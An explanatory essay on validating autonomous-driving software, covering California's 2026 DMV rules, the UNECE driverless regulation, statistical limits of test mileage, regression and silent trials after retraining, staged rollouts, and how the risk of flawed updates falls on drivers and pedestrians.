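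California now requires companies to test in a similar order. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says a company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. The mileage requirement for heavy trucks is ten times as high. By the zero-failure bound, 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about one per 17,000 miles, while human drivers in Waymo's areas have one injury crash per 265,000 miles. The required miles can therefore screen out a bad system, but they are too few to establish that a system is safe.

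Under California's new rules, a safety case must cover at least 14 areas, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Before allowing a commercial service, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require it to put test drivers back in its cars. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In 2023, the DMV revoked the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company allegedly misrepresented the crash. GM ended the robotaxi service but still uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver-assistance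 system.

| Rules | Before driverless release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permits in a fixed order, minimum mileage, safety case | Reports of crashes and stranded cars; restrictions or loss of the permit |
| US federal | Vehicle safety standards; a voluntary safety self-assessment | Reports of crashes and defects |
| UN | Safety management system, safety case and testing | Monitoring and reporting |

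Federal regulators act mainly after release. Covington notes that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on companies' self-assessments, which tend to be general descriptions.

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This approach suits learned models, because a model can pass any fixed list of tests and still fail in situations the tests don't cover. It also relies heavily on the authority's ability to examine a company's safety case.

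### What carries over to a retrained model

Software changes many times after its first approval. With hand-written code, engineers can often show that a change to parking doesn't affect emergency braking. Retraining can adjust every number in a neural network, so correcting how the car responds to school buses might also change how it behaves at roundabouts.

The old version's record is still useful. Any failure of the new version is either one that the old version would also have made or one that retraining introduced, so

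*F*(new) ≤ *F*(old) + *B*

where *B* is the rate of newly introduced failures. If the driving conditions stay the same, the old miles still limit *F*(old), and engineers need fresh evidence only for *B*. But the limits add up. If a company allows one new failure per million miles in each update, ten updates could add ten per million, so it has to keep measuring the total as well.

Regression testing looks for *B* by running each version through the same library of scenarios. It is good at catching old faults that have returned, but it can't find a new fault outside the library. Engineers also need to keep some scenarios out of training, because a model trained on all of them may pass only because it has learned those particular scenarios.

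A larger comparison runs both versions through many simulated scenes. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of a million scenes and the new one in 90:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 999,870 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 60 |

If retraining fixes 40 scenes and breaks 30 others, the number of failed scenes falls by only 10, which could easily be chance. If the 30 new failures involve children and the 40 fixed ones involved scraped bumpers, the new version is worse despite failing fewer scenes.

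Waymo compares each version's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases and links changes to particular engineering work. According to Favarò and colleagues, it also uses road data from older versions whose behaviour is still relevant, and its confidence in that data depends on how much has changed. They give no formula for this, so it remains a matter of judgement.

In a silent trial, the old version drives while the new one receives the same sensor data and proposes paths that the car doesn't follow. Suppose the two differ in an important way once per 1,000 miles, and the company will accept at most one new failure per million miles. Then at most 1 in 1,000 differences may be a failure, and showing this takes 3,000 differences with no failures. Collecting that many takes three million miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in less than a week. The trial requires as much driving as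 an ordinary road test, but the new model endangers nobody and reviewers have only 3,000 moments to check.

A silent trial is still an open-loop test, in which the new model doesn't control the car. The trial can therefore miss errors that build up over time. Engineers can look for these errors by starting a simulation at each moment when the model's choice differed from what the car did, with the model in control from then on.

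When the new version is ready for the road, a company can limit the harm from anything it has missed. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo can keep its cars out of difficult conditions such as dense fog, install the update gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and decide how much of that mileage each city gets. In California, some of these choices also need official approval. Waymo cites a November 2025 letter in which the DMV approved a change to its operating domain.

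Gradual release catches common faults much better than rare ones. If 5% of a fleet that drives four million miles a week gets the update first, those cars cover 200,000 miles in a week. A fault that occurs once per 20,000 miles will almost certainly show up in that time, but one that occurs once per million miles has only an 18% chance of showing up. In the school-bus case, most of Waymo's fleet already had the faulty release when the company's monitoring detected the first violation.

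Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems, requires the manufacturer to identify its software versions and notify the authority of relevant changes. The authority then decides whether to require new tests. Amendments proposed in April 2026 address the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Repeatability matters for learned models because two runs of the same test can start slightly differently, and the model may respond differently as a result.

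### Who bears the risk of a flawed update

Suppose an update introduces one dangerous failure per 100,000 miles. The table compares a supervised fleet about the size of Tesla's in early 2026 with a driverless fleet the size of Waymo's.

| Cars with the update | Miles a day | New failures a day | Crashes if drivers miss 1% | Crashes if drivers miss half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole supervised fleet | 20 million | 200 | 2 a day | 100 a day |
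| 1% of the supervised fleet | 200,000 | 2 | 1 in 50 days | 1 a day |
| Whole driverless fleet | 570,000 | 5.7 | 5.7 a day, with no drivers | 5.7 a day, with no drivers |

If drivers miss only 1% of the failures, the flawed update causes one-hundredth as many crashes per mile in the supervised fleet as in the driverless one. The company also gets many recordings of the problem for each crash, so it can correct the software before many people are hurt. These are good reasons to allow faster updates when a driver is in the car. But the supervised fleet drives 35 times as far, so it still has about a third as many crashes as the driverless fleet. A gradual release is therefore important for driver assistance too.

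The company also has to notice the fault. If drivers normally take over once every 500 miles, the first 1% of the fleet already has 400 takeovers a day, so two more won't stand out in a simple count.

The argument for faster updates fails when the new fault is sudden. If drivers miss half of these failures, the supervised fleet has 100 crashes a day. The victims may include people outside the car, such as the pedestrian behind the bus. A Tesla driver chose to use the system, benefits from it, can switch it off, and has the car's body and airbags for protection. The pedestrian has none of these advantages and never agreed to the test.

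Pedestrians have no more say over sharing the road with learner drivers or new car models than with supervised driving software. Society permits learners and new models because the benefits are large and public rules limit the danger. If supervised software reduces crashes overall, pedestrians may benefit too, but total crashes can fall while the danger to one group rises. Tesla's count of major collisions can miss those with pedestrians, because hitting one often doesn't set off an airbag. Regulation 171 also counts any collision after which someone needs medical help, so it better measures the harm to people outside the car.

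Public rules are also a weaker substitute for consent when the public can't examine the decision. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in European cities. Popa adds that Tesla asked the authorities to keep its safety file secret. Companies have some legitimate trade secrets, but crash and takeover rates involving pedestrians and cyclists don't need to be secret.

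A fair rule would let a company rely on the driver only for failures that drivers have been shown to catch. For failures too sudden for a driver to correct, the company would have to meet nearly the same standard as a robotaxi company before installing an update in customers' cars.
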